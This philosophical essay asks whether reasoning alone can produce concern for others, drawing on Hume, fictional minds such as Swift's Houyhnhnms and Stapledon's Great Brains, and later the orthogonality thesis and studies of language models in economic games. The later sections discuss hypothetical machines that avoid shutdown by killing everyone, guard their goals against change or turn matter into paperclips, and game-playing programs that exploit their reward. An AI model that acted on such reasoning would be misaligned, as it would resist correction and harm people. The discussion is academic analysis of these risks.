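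Compassion also has some of these faults. Most parents care much more about their own children doing well than about other people's children doing well. A defender of partiality could reply, as Aristotle did to Plato, that affection becomes very weak when it is spread over everybody. Nor does anyone feel eight times as much compassion for eight children as for one. To give each of the eight equal weight, people have to count them and act on the number, even if they feel no different. This strongly supports the view that reasoning can extend concern further than feeling would, but it is not evidence that reasoning can create concern, because the number of children who will die matters only to someone who would rather they lived.

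### Whether feeling is still needed

Even if Darwin and Churchland are right about how concern for others began, that concern might no longer depend on feeling. An adult who learned to care about people through affection might go on caring about them after the affection had gone, just as a child who learned to ride a bicycle with a parent holding the saddle can later ride without help.

Some of what Darwin says supports this. He thought habit could make people obey their consciences instantly, without a struggle, and that someone trying to rescue a person from a fire acts too quickly to feel pleasure or think about later regret. He also imagined a civilised man who reasons clearly and whose sympathies have been strengthened by habit. This man declares himself the supreme judge of his own conduct and says with Kant that he will not violate the dignity of humanity. He might not consult his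 feelings often.

The objection is weaker against Hume, who argues that some passion must be present whenever a person acts, whatever happened in childhood or the remote past. But he does not show that it must be a *social* passion. A man who had lost all sympathy might still be attached to being honest, or have Smith's love of what is honourable, and either would be enough to make him phone for an ambulance for a sick stranger. It is less clear that he would be doing it for the stranger's sake. He probably cares about the stranger if he would be just as content to learn that the stranger had recovered without his help, and probably cares more about his own character if he would feel he had missed a chance to do something honourable.

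Midgley would say that people need affection throughout their lives, not only while they are learning what matters. They have to revise their priorities when a parent falls ill or a friend betrays them, and someone who no longer cared about anybody would have little to go on except the priorities he had already settled on. He might manage quite well for years if nothing much changed. The reasoner at the station could not rely on old habits of concern in this way because it never had any.

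## Fictional minds governed by intellect alone

Almost every adult who reasons well was cared for as a child, so it is hard to find a real mind like the reasoner at the station. Writers of fiction can invent one. Jonathan Swift's rational horses, H. G. Wells's Martians, Olaf Stapledon's Great Brains and the Vulcans of *Star Trek* come fairly close.

A story about a mind governed by intellect alone is at most weak evidence that such a mind is logically possible, since one could also write a readable novel about a mathematician who squares the circle with ruler and compass, which is impossible. A story cannot show what such a mind would do, because the author decides that. Stapledon's Great Brains torture their captives, but another writer could have had them build hospitals. The stories are still useful because the author has to give the mind something to do. We can then ask what it wants,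 where the want comes from, and whether the author has added or removed a social motive without saying so.

### Swift's Houyhnhnms

In the fourth part of Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726, Luminarium edition), Gulliver reaches a country ruled by Houyhnhnms, talking horses who try to follow reason in everything. Yahoos, filthy and quarrelsome animals that look like humans, pull loads for them. His Houyhnhnm master tells Gulliver that reason alone is enough to govern a rational creature, and that humans need laws only because they have so little of it.

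The Houyhnhnms have no fondness for their own foals but educate them carefully because it is rational to do so. Gulliver's master shows his neighbour's foals the same affection as his own. A family with two male foals will swap one for a female from a family with two females, which slightly resembles Plato's plan for raising children in common. One mare is as cheerful as everyone else during a visit, although her husband died that morning and she arrived late because she had to decide where to put his body.

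The impartial benevolence of Swift's Houyhnhnms is more like one of Darwin's social instincts than a conclusion they reached by thinking, even though it seems to have hardly any feeling behind it. Gulliver says that nature gave them their disposition to virtue, and they believe that nature teaches them "to love the whole species". They use reason only to single out individuals of greater virtue. Swift gives them goodwill towards every horse but no special love for their own families.

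That goodwill does not extend to Yahoos. The only question the Houyhnhnms have ever debated is whether to exterminate them. Speakers in favour complain that Yahoos suck the cows' teats, kill the cats and trample the oats. Gulliver's master proposes castrating the young ones instead, which would make them easier to handle and eventually end the species "without destroying life". He also recommends breeding asses, which can start work at five years old, while Yahoos cannot until twelve. Apart from his remark about not destroying life, nobody in Gulliver's account considers the Yahoos' interests. The Houyhnhnms are supposedly dispassionate, but one speaker cites their violent hatred of Yahoos as evidence that Yahoos are not native to the country.

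Maclean used the Houyhnhnms in her criticism of Singer, and they suit her purpose well. They no longer accept "because he is mine" as a reason for favouring someone, but they still accept "because he is one of us". Singer could answer that they stopped reasoning too soon. Swift gives them no argument for limiting their concern to their own species, but that limit was also his choice as the author.

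The Houyhnhnms' assembly objects to Gulliver's master keeping Gulliver, whom it considers a Yahoo, in his house and apparently enjoying his company. The master would have been content to keep Gulliver but sends him away, because the Houyhnhnms think nobody can disobey reason and still claim to be rational. As Gulliver's boat leaves, a sorrel nag, a servant from a breed the Houyhnhnms consider less gifted, keeps calling to him to take care of himself. Critics disagree about whether Swift wanted readers to admire the Houyhnhnms, but the one who shows the plainest affection for an outsider is among the least intellectual of them.

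### Wells's Martians

The invaders in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) are little more than heads. They reproduce by budding, and instead of digesting food they inject themselves with the blood of living animals, preferably humans. In the chapter *What We Saw from the Ruined House* (Standard Ebooks edition), the narrator suggests that they descend from beings rather like us, whose brains and hands grew at the expense of the rest of the body. Without the body, he says, the brain would "of course" become "a mere selfish intelligence", with no emotional basis.

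The narrator's "of course" rests on two assumptions. The first is that emotions depend on the body's glands and organs, which may be partly true. The second is that a mind without emotions would be selfish. Hume would have disagreed with the second, because wanting to save oneself is also a passion, so a mind without passions would be as indifferent to its own death as to anyone else's.

The Martians in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* clearly want to survive. Mars is growing colder, and they look at Earth with "envious eyes" because invading it is their only escape from a destruction that has been approaching for generations. They prepare with almost perfect unanimity, and the narrator watches as many as six of them do complicated work together in silence, apparently by reading each other's thoughts. A purely selfish Martian might have asked why it should let the others fire it at another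 planet for the sake of its descendants. Wells gives these selfish intelligences envy and what looks very much like loyalty to their own kind.

He also explains their cruelty differently, saying that necessity "hardened their hearts". Before judging them, he says, we should remember what Europeans did to the Tasmanians, whom he wrongly believed to have died out. The European settlers had glands, families and the full range of human emotions. If they could wage a war of extermination, we don't need a lack of emotion to explain why the Martians do. Like many human groups, the Martians may care about one another but not about outsiders.

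### Stapledon's Great Brains

Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) is an imaginary history of the human race over millions of years. In the chapter *Man Remakes Himself* (Standard Ebooks edition), a future species grows a human brain inside a concrete turret forty feet across, with a pump for a heart and a chemical factory in place of a stomach. Its only instincts are curiosity and constructiveness. It feels no anger, tenderness or group loyalty, and it responds with cold approval when its servants devote their lives to it.

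The Great Brain comes to rule its makers, and governs them well because it wants healthy and peaceful servants. It can predict what they will put up with, although their emotions are foreign to it. Like Kant's shopkeeper, it treats people properly because this serves its own ends. After three thousand years it has its servants build ten thousand more brains, only because it needs colleagues for its research. When progress stalls and the servants rebel, the Brains kill nearly all of them and keep a few in cages for experiments. Some of these captives are kept alive with their brains spread out on a laboratory table.

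Stapledon describes the Brains as having only curiosity and constructiveness, but when frustrated they grow jealous of their servants' friendships and lovemaking, and begin to treat them less justly. A mind with only those two motives would have no reason for such jealousy. The jealousy isn't needed to explain the experiments, since curiosity would be enough if no other motive restrained it.

The Brains had assumed that people valued love and art out of stupidity. By experimenting on their captives, they eventually learn to tell passing cravings, which clear thinking would get rid of, from things that people value with as much conviction as the Brains value knowledge. People value one another, for instance, and will sometimes sacrifice themselves for others. The Brains conclude that their own worst failing is "the limitation of their insight into values", which they attribute to having too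 little body and too little of the lower brain.

Of all the passages in the four works, this is the most encouraging for a rationalist, because beings without sympathy discover by reasoning that they have been blind to something important. But the discovery does not make them care about their captives. They reason that perfect knowledge requires a more balanced mind than theirs, so they use the captives to design a new species capable of love. Stapledon compares them to a blind race that studies physics and invents eyes. They later fail to sympathise with the new species and try to tyrannise it. A rationalist can object that Stapledon has made them stop thinking at a convenient point. If they accept that people's love for one another is as valuable as knowledge, they ought at least to wonder whether they may destroy that love to gain knowledge.

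### Star Trek's Vulcans

Umbrello points out in *Star Trek's Stoics* (2015) that the Vulcans feel strong emotions but have learned to control them, despite their reputation for having none. In the series, they were once so violent that they nearly wiped themselves out, until a reformer called Surak taught them to master their emotions through logic. Surak's followers already wanted their people to survive, so logic did not have to give them that aim.

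The best-known Vulcan, the half-human Mr Spock, is attached to his captain, James Kirk. *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch Amok Time* (2015) recounts an episode in which Spock believes he has killed Kirk. When a Vulcan elder wishes him a long and prosperous life, he replies that he will have neither, because he has killed his friend. He later grins when he finds Kirk alive. In a line from another episode, included in a collection of quotations at MIT, he tells Kirk that a starship "also runs on loyalty to one man".

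Another episode gives Vulcans affective empathy that works at a distance. In dialogue that the magazine Reactor quotes, Spock has heard 400 Vulcan minds die and tells the ship's doctor that humans find the death of one person easier to understand than the death of a million. Although he is famous for suppressing his own feelings, he suggests that human history would have been less bloody if people had felt their neighbours' deaths. His empathy also seems partial to Vulcans, since he mentions hearing only them when billions of other people died in the same star system.

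### A mind with no wants

None of these authors describes a mind that has only intellect. All their creatures want something, and if Hume is right, they have to, because a mind with no wants would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Even Kant says something similar in his lectures, which the philosopher David Chalmers quotes in *Sentience and Moral Status*. Kant says that rational beings who could not feel pleasure or displeasure would know about everything "without being moved by" any of it.

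"Intellect alone" must therefore mean either a thinker that never acts or an intellect with a goal that has nothing to do with other people. The reasoner at the station has such a goal, since it wants to finish its proof. If it wanted nothing, it would never have set out for the library and so would not have walked past the sick man. People who say that a pure intellect would not care about us are right about a thinker that never acts, but such a thinker would not care about itself either. This does not show that a highly intelligent being that does act would be ruthless, which depends on what it wants and on whether reasoning could change what it wants.

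A mind without wants might still do things by reflex, but strictly speaking it would do nothing on purpose. Chalmers discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on radios, but not because he wants to hear the news or expects to enjoy it. Some philosophers deny that this man wants to turn them on at all.

A few real people have come close to the inert thinker. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients with damage to structures deep in the brain. They had normal intellect and little or no difficulty moving, but they did very little unless someone stimulated them. Two also had repetitive habits that resembled compulsions. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* adds that people with this syndrome lose interest in things that used to motivate them, seem emotionally flat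 and experience a "mental emptiness". This suggests that a mind with no wants might not even think much. But these patients may still have had some wants that the damage kept them from acting on, so they are not a perfect example.

### McGinn on logic and emotion

McGinn, in *Emotion and Logic*, thinks *Star Trek* is wrong to treat emotion as the enemy of logic. People also make mistakes because they are lazy, prejudiced or distracted, and someone can love deeply and still reason flawlessly. He then makes a stronger claim, that reasoning requires emotion:

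1. Reasoning is something we do for a purpose.
2. To do something for a purpose, we need a motive, such as a desire for the truth, pleasure in reasoning well or a love of logic.
3. Motives like these are emotions.
4. So a conscious living being with no emotions could not reason.

McGinn concludes that a seemingly emotionless Spock is either impossible or secretly emotional. He leaves machines out of the argument. Stapledon's Great Brain fits his view quite well, since it takes "intense delight" in using its hands.

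Some reasoning needs no motive. Someone who finds an empty platform may realise that the train has gone without trying to work anything out. But nobody gets through a long proof that way, so McGinn is probably right that sustained reasoning needs a motive.

It is less clear that the motive has to be an emotion. Chalmers imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who consciously perceive, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. He mainly asks whether we would have duties to such beings, but they are also a good test of McGinn's claim. Chalmers says they could pursue a goal such as advancing science because they judged it important. He points out that we do many dull things without much feeling, and cites research suggesting that wanting and liking depend on different brain systems and that each can occur without the other.

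Declan Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, takes a view closer to McGinn's. He thinks when we feel a desire for something, we feel pleasure at the thought of having it or displeasure at the thought of not having it. He warns that people who try to imagine a being without feelings often imagine one with weak feelings, or one that has lost only bodily pleasure. An injured motorcyclist on a powerful anaesthetic, for example, may have no sensations and still be pleased that he survived the crash.

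The warning is sound and applies to most of the minds in these stories. But Smithies accepts that a person can judge something to be good without feeling anything, and Chalmers need only add that such a judgement can move someone to act. The research on wanting and liking gives him some support, but its subjects were capable of both, so it doesn't show whether a being that had never liked anything would want anything. McGinn's claim is convincing if "emotion" includes any wish or mild interest, but he has not shown that the reasoner must feel something.

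Even if McGinn is right, the emotions that reasoning requires need not be social ones. A mathematician may love truth and elegant proofs but pay little attention to his family. The reasoner could be as passionate about its work as McGinn thinks Spock is about science, and still leave the man on the steps. Chalmers says that his Vulcans may have the goal of helping those around them. If this is coherent, moral concern without feeling is possible. But he stipulates this goal, much as Swift stipulated the Houyhnhnms' benevolence, so his example does not show that the Vulcans could have reached it by reasoning.

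### Whether wanting truth or consistency is enough

A rationalist can agree that a mind needs desires but reply that any good reasoner already has the ones it needs, a desire for the truth and the dislike of inconsistency that Singer described. If other people's pain matters, a reasoner's desire for the truth will lead it to discover this, and its dislike of inconsistency will lead it to act accordingly.

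A desire to know the truth would do little to make a reasoner act morally, because knowing the truth is enough to satisfy it. If the reasoner discovered that it ought to phone for help, its curiosity would be satisfied and it could carry on to the library. The Great Brains do much the same when they learn the value of love and treat it as a research result. A desire for consistency might do more, since the reasoner could be uneasy if it believed that it ought to phone and didn't. But it would first have to believe that it ought to phone, and Ruth, the egoist with the aspirin, can refuse to help Tom without contradicting herself.

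A more promising suggestion is that a reasoner might want its goals to be worth pursuing. It would then ask whether finishing its proof was really more important than helping the man, and change its plans if the answer was no. If his pain gives everyone a reason to help, such a reasoner could come to care about him without ever having felt affection. The four stories do not count against this, because their characters are written never to question their deepest aims. Even after the Great Brains understand what they lack, they start their next argument from the premise that it is their nature to care most about knowing. But a mind can reason very well without wanting its goals to be worth pursuing, just as someone can spend forty years getting better at chess without ever asking whether it was worth the time.

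## Whether knowing what is right brings a motive to do it

A professor of moral philosophy has written the best book on the duty to rescue. On her way to lecture about it, she passes the man on the station steps, sees that he needs help, and thinks that she ought to phone for an ambulance. She then walks on, feeling no reluctance or guilt, and gives an excellent lecture.

The professor seems to be an amoralist, since she knows what she ought to do but has no motive to do it. Motivational internalists, who think that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motive to act, have to deny that she sincerely judged that she ought to phone. Externalists think she did. In their view, wanting to do what is right is separate from knowing what it is, and she lacks a desire that most people have.

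Ordinary weakness of will is compatible with internalism. If the professor had felt a slight pull towards the phone but walked on because she was late, she would have had a motive, but one outweighed by a stronger one. Many internalists also allow exceptions. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, describes a conditional version in which a moral judgement motivates people if they are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. Someone with severe depression may know that she ought to answer a friend's letter and feel no inclination to do it. But the professor isn't depressed, and her reasoning seems sound.

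### What the professor means by "ought"

Internalists usually say that the professor does not mean what she says. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought such people use "ought" as if it were in inverted commas, so when she says she ought to phone, she means that other people call phoning a duty. Other internalists say that she has never fully grasped the moral concept, however fluently she uses the word.

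Externalists can point to her book. If it argues that nearly everyone is wrong about how much we owe to strangers abroad, she can hardly be reporting popular opinion. An internalist might answer that she is working out what other people's principles imply, as an unbeliever might show that the faithful have misread their own dietary laws. That is possible, but less convincing the more original her book is.

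Internalism draws its appeal from everyday cases. If a man tells us that eating meat is wrong and then orders a steak without hesitation, we doubt that he believes it. But externalists can explain this too, since most people want to do what they think is right and we expect him to want the same. The two sides can agree about everything the man will say and do, and their remaining disagreement is partly about which states of mind should count as moral judgements.

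Even if internalism is true, its bearing on whether intelligence leads to moral concern depends on why it is true. A sentimentalist can say that judging an act to be right partly consists in wanting to do it or feeling approval of it. A being with no such desires or feelings would then be unable to make moral judgements, and more intelligence wouldn't help. A rationalist says that seeing the truth of a moral claim produces the desire to act on it. Only the rationalist's explanation gives us reason to expect that a being who starts without concern for others could acquire that concern by reasoning.

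### Williams on the amoralist

At the start of *Morality* (1972), the English philosopher Bernard Williams describes an amoralist, a man who is unmoved by moral considerations but who, like a gangster in a film, is fond of his mother and his child. This man already does some things for other people simply because they need them. Williams thought the man could come to consider more people if his sympathy and imagination extended further, without having to learn a wholly new way of thinking. But if someone cared about nobody, Williams thought it would be idiotic to try to argue them into morality, though he did not regard this as a defect in morality.

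In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from motives he already has. For example, a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink petrol that he mistakes for gin, because he would not want it if he knew what it was. Deliberation includes imagining what an outcome would be like and noticing that two aims conflict, so it can change people's wants considerably, but it always starts from something they already care about.

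Philosophers also call this view internalism, though it is about reasons rather than moral judgements. It implies that if nothing the professor cares about could lead her to want to help, she has no reason to phone, even if she is right that phoning is her duty. Williams accepted uncomfortable results like this. In a later essay he discusses a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. We can call the man selfish, brutal and ungrateful, and wish he were different, but Williams thought that insisting he has a reason to be kinder added only bluff. Kantians reply that this lets people escape the demands of reason by being callous enough.

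### Smith on changes of mind

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the Australian philosopher Michael Smith defends a conditional internalism, on which someone who judges that an act is right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. He compares the amoralist to a woman blind from birth who can name the colour of any object correctly because a machine lets her feel on her skin how surfaces reflect light. People disagree about whether she fully understands the word "red", and her accuracy cannot settle the matter, because they disagree about whether accuracy is enough. Smith thinks the amoralist's accuracy about duty likewise cannot settle whether the amoralist fully understands moral words.

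Smith's main argument concerns people who change their minds. Suppose you plan to vote for one party because you think you ought to, but a friend convinces you that you ought to vote for its opponent. If you are a good and strong-willed person, your motive changes too. Internalists can explain this easily. According to Smith, externalists must say that you had a general desire to do whatever is right, which now motivates you to vote for the other party. He thinks this would make a fetish of morality, because good people care directly about honesty, their friends and the suffering of strangers, not only about doing whatever is right.

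This criticism is too harsh. A nurse who has just become convinced that she must report a colleague's mistakes may not yet feel any enthusiasm for it, and may be moved mainly by a wish to do what is right. She can also care directly about her patients. An externalist can therefore explain changes of motive without making good people look strange.

Smith thinks that to judge an act right is, roughly, to believe that we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. He hopes that fully rational people would all want the same things in the same circumstances, and he takes some encouragement from how often moral arguments produce agreement. If he is right, the reasoner at the station would want to phone for help once it was fully rational. But people who argue about morality usually have similar upbringings and feelings, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a mind with a very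 different starting point would come to want.

### The orthogonality thesis

This dispute now extends to machines that may one day be far more intelligent than we are. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the orthogonality thesis, that "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible. A machine with the paperclip goal might turn all available matter, including us, into paperclips.

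The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, since a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with a strong desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

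Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong. If some beliefs do motivate, a machine might still have desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. He adds that a machine might lack whatever extra faculty is needed to fully understand moral facts.

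Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent machine would have a reason to keep a goal as trivial as making paperclips, because changing a goal rarely serves that goal. The machine can predict that there will be fewer paperclips if it stops wanting them. In a summary of his own paper, Dung compares this to wanting his football team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, which would be bad for the team he now supports.

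Bostrom points out some exceptions. An agent might adopt a new goal so that partners who can inspect its motives will trust it, or it might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that acts from compassion. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines a stronger machine that captures the paperclip maker and demands that it adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees, and will destroy it and every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The paperclip maker rewrites its goal because doing so gets it the most paperclips.

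The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for inferring from it that hostile machines are likely. The criticism is fair as a point of logic, because brilliant machines with no concern for us could be possible but very rare, depending on how people build them.

### Whether a clever machine would reconsider its goal

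Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that warnings about superintelligent machines use "intelligence" in two senses. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible if intelligence means skill at reaching a given goal. But people fear a superintelligent machine because it would surpass us at nearly everything, and one thing humans can do is reflect on their goals. A person brought up to count sand grains could wonder whether it was worth doing, and stop. A machine that surpassed us at everything should be able to do the same.

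Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about such a program suppose that it could realise that it will lose if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They never suppose that it might realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. If the program can think about being turned off, they see no reason why it could not also question whether winning is worth pursuing.

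It probably could question the game, but their own examples suggest that questioning a goal is not enough to replace it. In one, an adult lets a child win at chess so that they both enjoy the game, but the adult already wanted the child to have a good time. In the other, a general gives up a battle to win the war. She changes her plan intelligently, but only to win a victory she wanted all along. Neither acquires a new final aim by reflecting.

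Häggström replies that the program could consider whether killing everyone is bad, but might conclude that it isn't. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and the program would win just as often after killing everyone, then "killing everyone is bad" is false too. This reply works only if "bad" has that meaning for the program. Someone who believes in objective moral truths will say that the program has misunderstood the word, and Häggström acknowledges that his reply does not rule this out.

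He also concedes that the argument from goal stability is partly circular. Asked why the paperclip maker could not see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, he answered that a machine that switched goals for this reason had never *simply* wanted paperclips, and must have wanted them only until it found something worthier. But this answer assumes that a mind can have a final goal that no insight would change, which the other side denies.

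The argument establishes more about a machine that judges everything by one precise goal than about minds with many vague aims. Bostrom suggests that people let their values drift partly because they do not know exactly what those values are, and a machine might be in the same position. Häggström treats our flexibility as a sign of confusion, and says the closest human match to the paperclip maker's dedication is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. But many addicts desperately wish they didn't want the drug. Their aims conflict, and reflection gives them a reason to side with one against another. Corabi (2017), in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, suggests that such conflicts might even leave a superintelligent machine unable to act.

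Dung gives a simpler answer to Müller and Cannon. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with a superintelligent machine being excellent at moral reasoning, because the machine might still not care about what is right. If its only goal is to make paperclips, its conclusions about duty give it no reason to adopt a different one.

People sometimes revise their final goals, so Dung has to explain why a machine would not. He first suggests that our real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody abandons through reasoning. This is unconvincing, because most people want things for their own sake that have little to do with staying alive, and hunger strikers are willing to die for some of them. His better answer is that training may fix a machine's goals through a process separate from its reasoning, so its goals and intelligence need not develop together as a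 human's do.

### Whether some skills come only with some goals

Peter Railton doubts that general intelligence and ethical sensitivity would develop separately. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he describes ethical sensitivity as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond appropriately to them. In a passage that Dung quotes, he proposes that this capacity may share a root with the capacity to respond well to evidence. If so, a machine with high general intelligence might have ethical sensitivity that would be hard to remove without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Some of his evidence comes from psychopaths, who he says have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones.

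This would make a brilliant, ruthless machine unlikely, though not impossible, unless somebody set out to build one. The suggestion is more promising than the idea that a fully formed mind will one day reflect and reform. Children learn what a promise is among people they care about, largely by making promises and seeing what happens when they break them. A mind that learned about people in a similar way might come to care about them in the process.

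However, "responding" to someone's loneliness can mean exploiting it or treating the person's interests as mattering. A confidence trickster detects loneliness very quickly and responds in a way that suits his own purposes. Railton's proposal works only if general learning produces the second kind of response. Detecting loneliness clearly helps in understanding and predicting people, but it is harder to see why caring about it would.

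Dung thinks that current training methods tend to support the orthogonality thesis. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, and training strengthens whichever ones earn a reward. Designers can choose almost any reward, as long as it isn't too rare. If they choose badly, programs often become very good at something pointless. For example, some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by going in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended.

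Programs can learn a video game in pursuit of almost any reward, but Dung leaves open whether they could learn the whole range of difficult real-world tasks that way. Perhaps only a mind with certain goals can learn some abilities. Dung also notes that his argument may not extend to systems trained by other methods, and that some of those systems may not have goals at all.

Even if some abilities require certain goals, those goals may not be moral ones. A learner that cared only about paperclips might never explore the world enough to understand it, so perhaps a good learner has to be curious. But Stapledon's fictional Great Brains kept people in cages to satisfy their extreme curiosity. To support moral rationalism, an ability would have to be one that a mind can acquire only by caring about others for their own sake. The ability to earn lasting trust is a plausible candidate, because people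 quickly notice when someone is only using them, though a being that could imitate concern perfectly might earn their trust without caring about them.

### Whether moral truth would move a machine

A different argument for moral machines combines three claims from moral philosophy:

1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. A sufficiently intelligent being could find out what they are.
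3. Anyone who knows what is right is moved to do it (internalism).

If all three are true, a superintelligent machine would seem bound to act morally. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), Olle Häggström counted moral realism among four possible difficulties for Bostrom's view, though he himself is sceptical. In a later paper, he calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and requires its internalism to be strong enough that anyone who knows the moral truth acts on it. A slight motive would not be enough, since a machine might have a weak motive to spare us and a much stronger one to make paperclips.

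Realism and internalism are both common views among metaethicists, who study the nature of moral judgement. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism, while 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent externalism. But the argument needs both realism and internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent of metaethicists would hold both. Dung thinks it clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

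Dung objects that internalism only limits what we may call a sincere moral judgement, and doesn't predict how moral knowledge will affect a mind. Strong internalism allows for a machine that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

A realist might reply that the machine would not really know that killing is wrong, and that a superintelligent being should not have such a gap in its knowledge. But the realist still has to show that intelligence alone brings the motive, whether or not moral knowledge includes being moved to act. If it does, the machine could lack the motive and still know everything the professor knows, predict every moral judgement anyone would make, and miss nothing that would help it produce paperclips. If it doesn't, the machine may have complete moral knowledge and not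 act on it.

Dung's objection is decisive against internalists whose claim is only about what moral words mean. It is less effective against rationalists who think that understanding another person's pain produces a motive, much as understanding a proof produces belief. This is a prediction about minds, and it could be true. But it needs its own support, and a survey of philosophers who accept internalism for many different reasons provides none.

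Even a machine that found the moral truth and acted on it might be bad for us. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* points out that humans may not matter much by the values on which such machines converge. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that only pleasure has value. A moral machine would then rearrange all matter into whatever form produced the most pleasure, and human brains are not an efficient form. Bostrom proposed leaving us the Milky Way and converting the rest of the universe. Such a machine would count our pleasure like anyone else's, but few of us would feel that it cared about us.

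### What people expect of intelligent machines

Most people seem to assume that intelligence and morality go together. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine studies in Britain. They report 3,895 participants, but the individual study sizes add up to 3,913. In four pilot studies, people read experts' forecasts about AI, or descriptions of one system that was more or less intelligent or had suddenly improved, and expected more intelligent systems to be more moral. The five main studies compared a machine called OmegaAI with a man called Tom.

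| Study | Participants | What people read or did | Effect of higher intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 695 | Read that Tom or OmegaAI was very high or very low in intelligence or morality | Accounted for about 11% of the variation in morality ratings |
| 1b | 739 | Rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough raised its intelligence or morality | Raised morality ratings by about 0.2 points for Tom and 1.1 for OmegaAI, on a seven-point scale |
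| 2a | 353 | As in 1a, with intelligence defined as skill at achieving any goal | Accounted for about 50% of the variation in moral competence and 16% in moral motivation |
| 2b | 362 | As in 1b, with the same definition | Raised moral motivation by 0.56 standard deviations for Tom and 1.07 for OmegaAI |
| 3 | 365 | Said directly how much a rise in intelligence would change other traits | Expected rise in moral motivation of 0.89 standard deviations for Tom and 0.92 for OmegaAI |

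Moral competence here means understanding moral norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act is wrong. Moral motivation means wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. It makes sense to expect a more intelligent machine to be more morally competent, and participants did expect a greater increase in competence than in motivation. But they also thought that a machine that had merely become better at achieving its goals, whatever they were, would care more about people. These effects are large by the standards of psychology, although participants were judging short descriptions and had little other information.

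The participants still did not think intelligent machines were safe. They generally trusted OmegaAI more when it was more intelligent, but the effect of intelligence on perceived danger varied between studies. In the last study, they expected a more intelligent OmegaAI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. This is sensible, since a more capable agent can do more damage even if it means well.

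Myers and Everett cite research in which more capable AI models agree more closely with human moral judgements, which may encourage the assumption that intelligence produces moral concern. They attribute the agreement largely to companies training models to give answers that people approve of, to follow written principles, and to withstand attempts to provoke bad behaviour. They say that an equally capable model does not show the same agreement if it never had this training or if the training has been removed. If so, the correlation is not evidence for the assumption. Ability probably does contribute something to the agreement, because a model has to understand a moral question before training can teach it to answer well.

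### Models that reason before they share

Experiments with economic games test more directly how reasoning affects a model's behaviour. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado had models play a game in which each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pool. Each player then receives an equal share of double the pool. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own points. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first, contributed 96 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons first, contributed 20 per cent of the time. Asking GPT-4o to reason in five or six steps cut its contributions by nearly half.

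David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where models played a repeated game and could pay to punish or reward one another. Some ordinary models kept cooperating at a high level, while reasoning models such as o1 struggled to cooperate.

These results are some evidence against the view that more reasoning makes a mind more generous. They do not show that reasoning removes concern for others, because the models may have had none to begin with. GPT-4o may share because people in its training data tend to say they would, and o1 may keep its points because that is the standard textbook answer. Keeping the points also harms no one. These models are early by the standards of late 2026, and companies can train later ones to reason their way to sharing, but that would be evidence of the effects of training more than of reasoning.

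### Concern without feeling

If people can train a machine to share, they might also be able to train it to care about others. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that a machine without feelings could still value others. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a person's idea of a good life includes attachments to others, so that the flourishing of those others becomes part of it. In humans this usually involves affection. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that "a robust disposition to weigh the flourishing of others" could take the place of affection in a machine.

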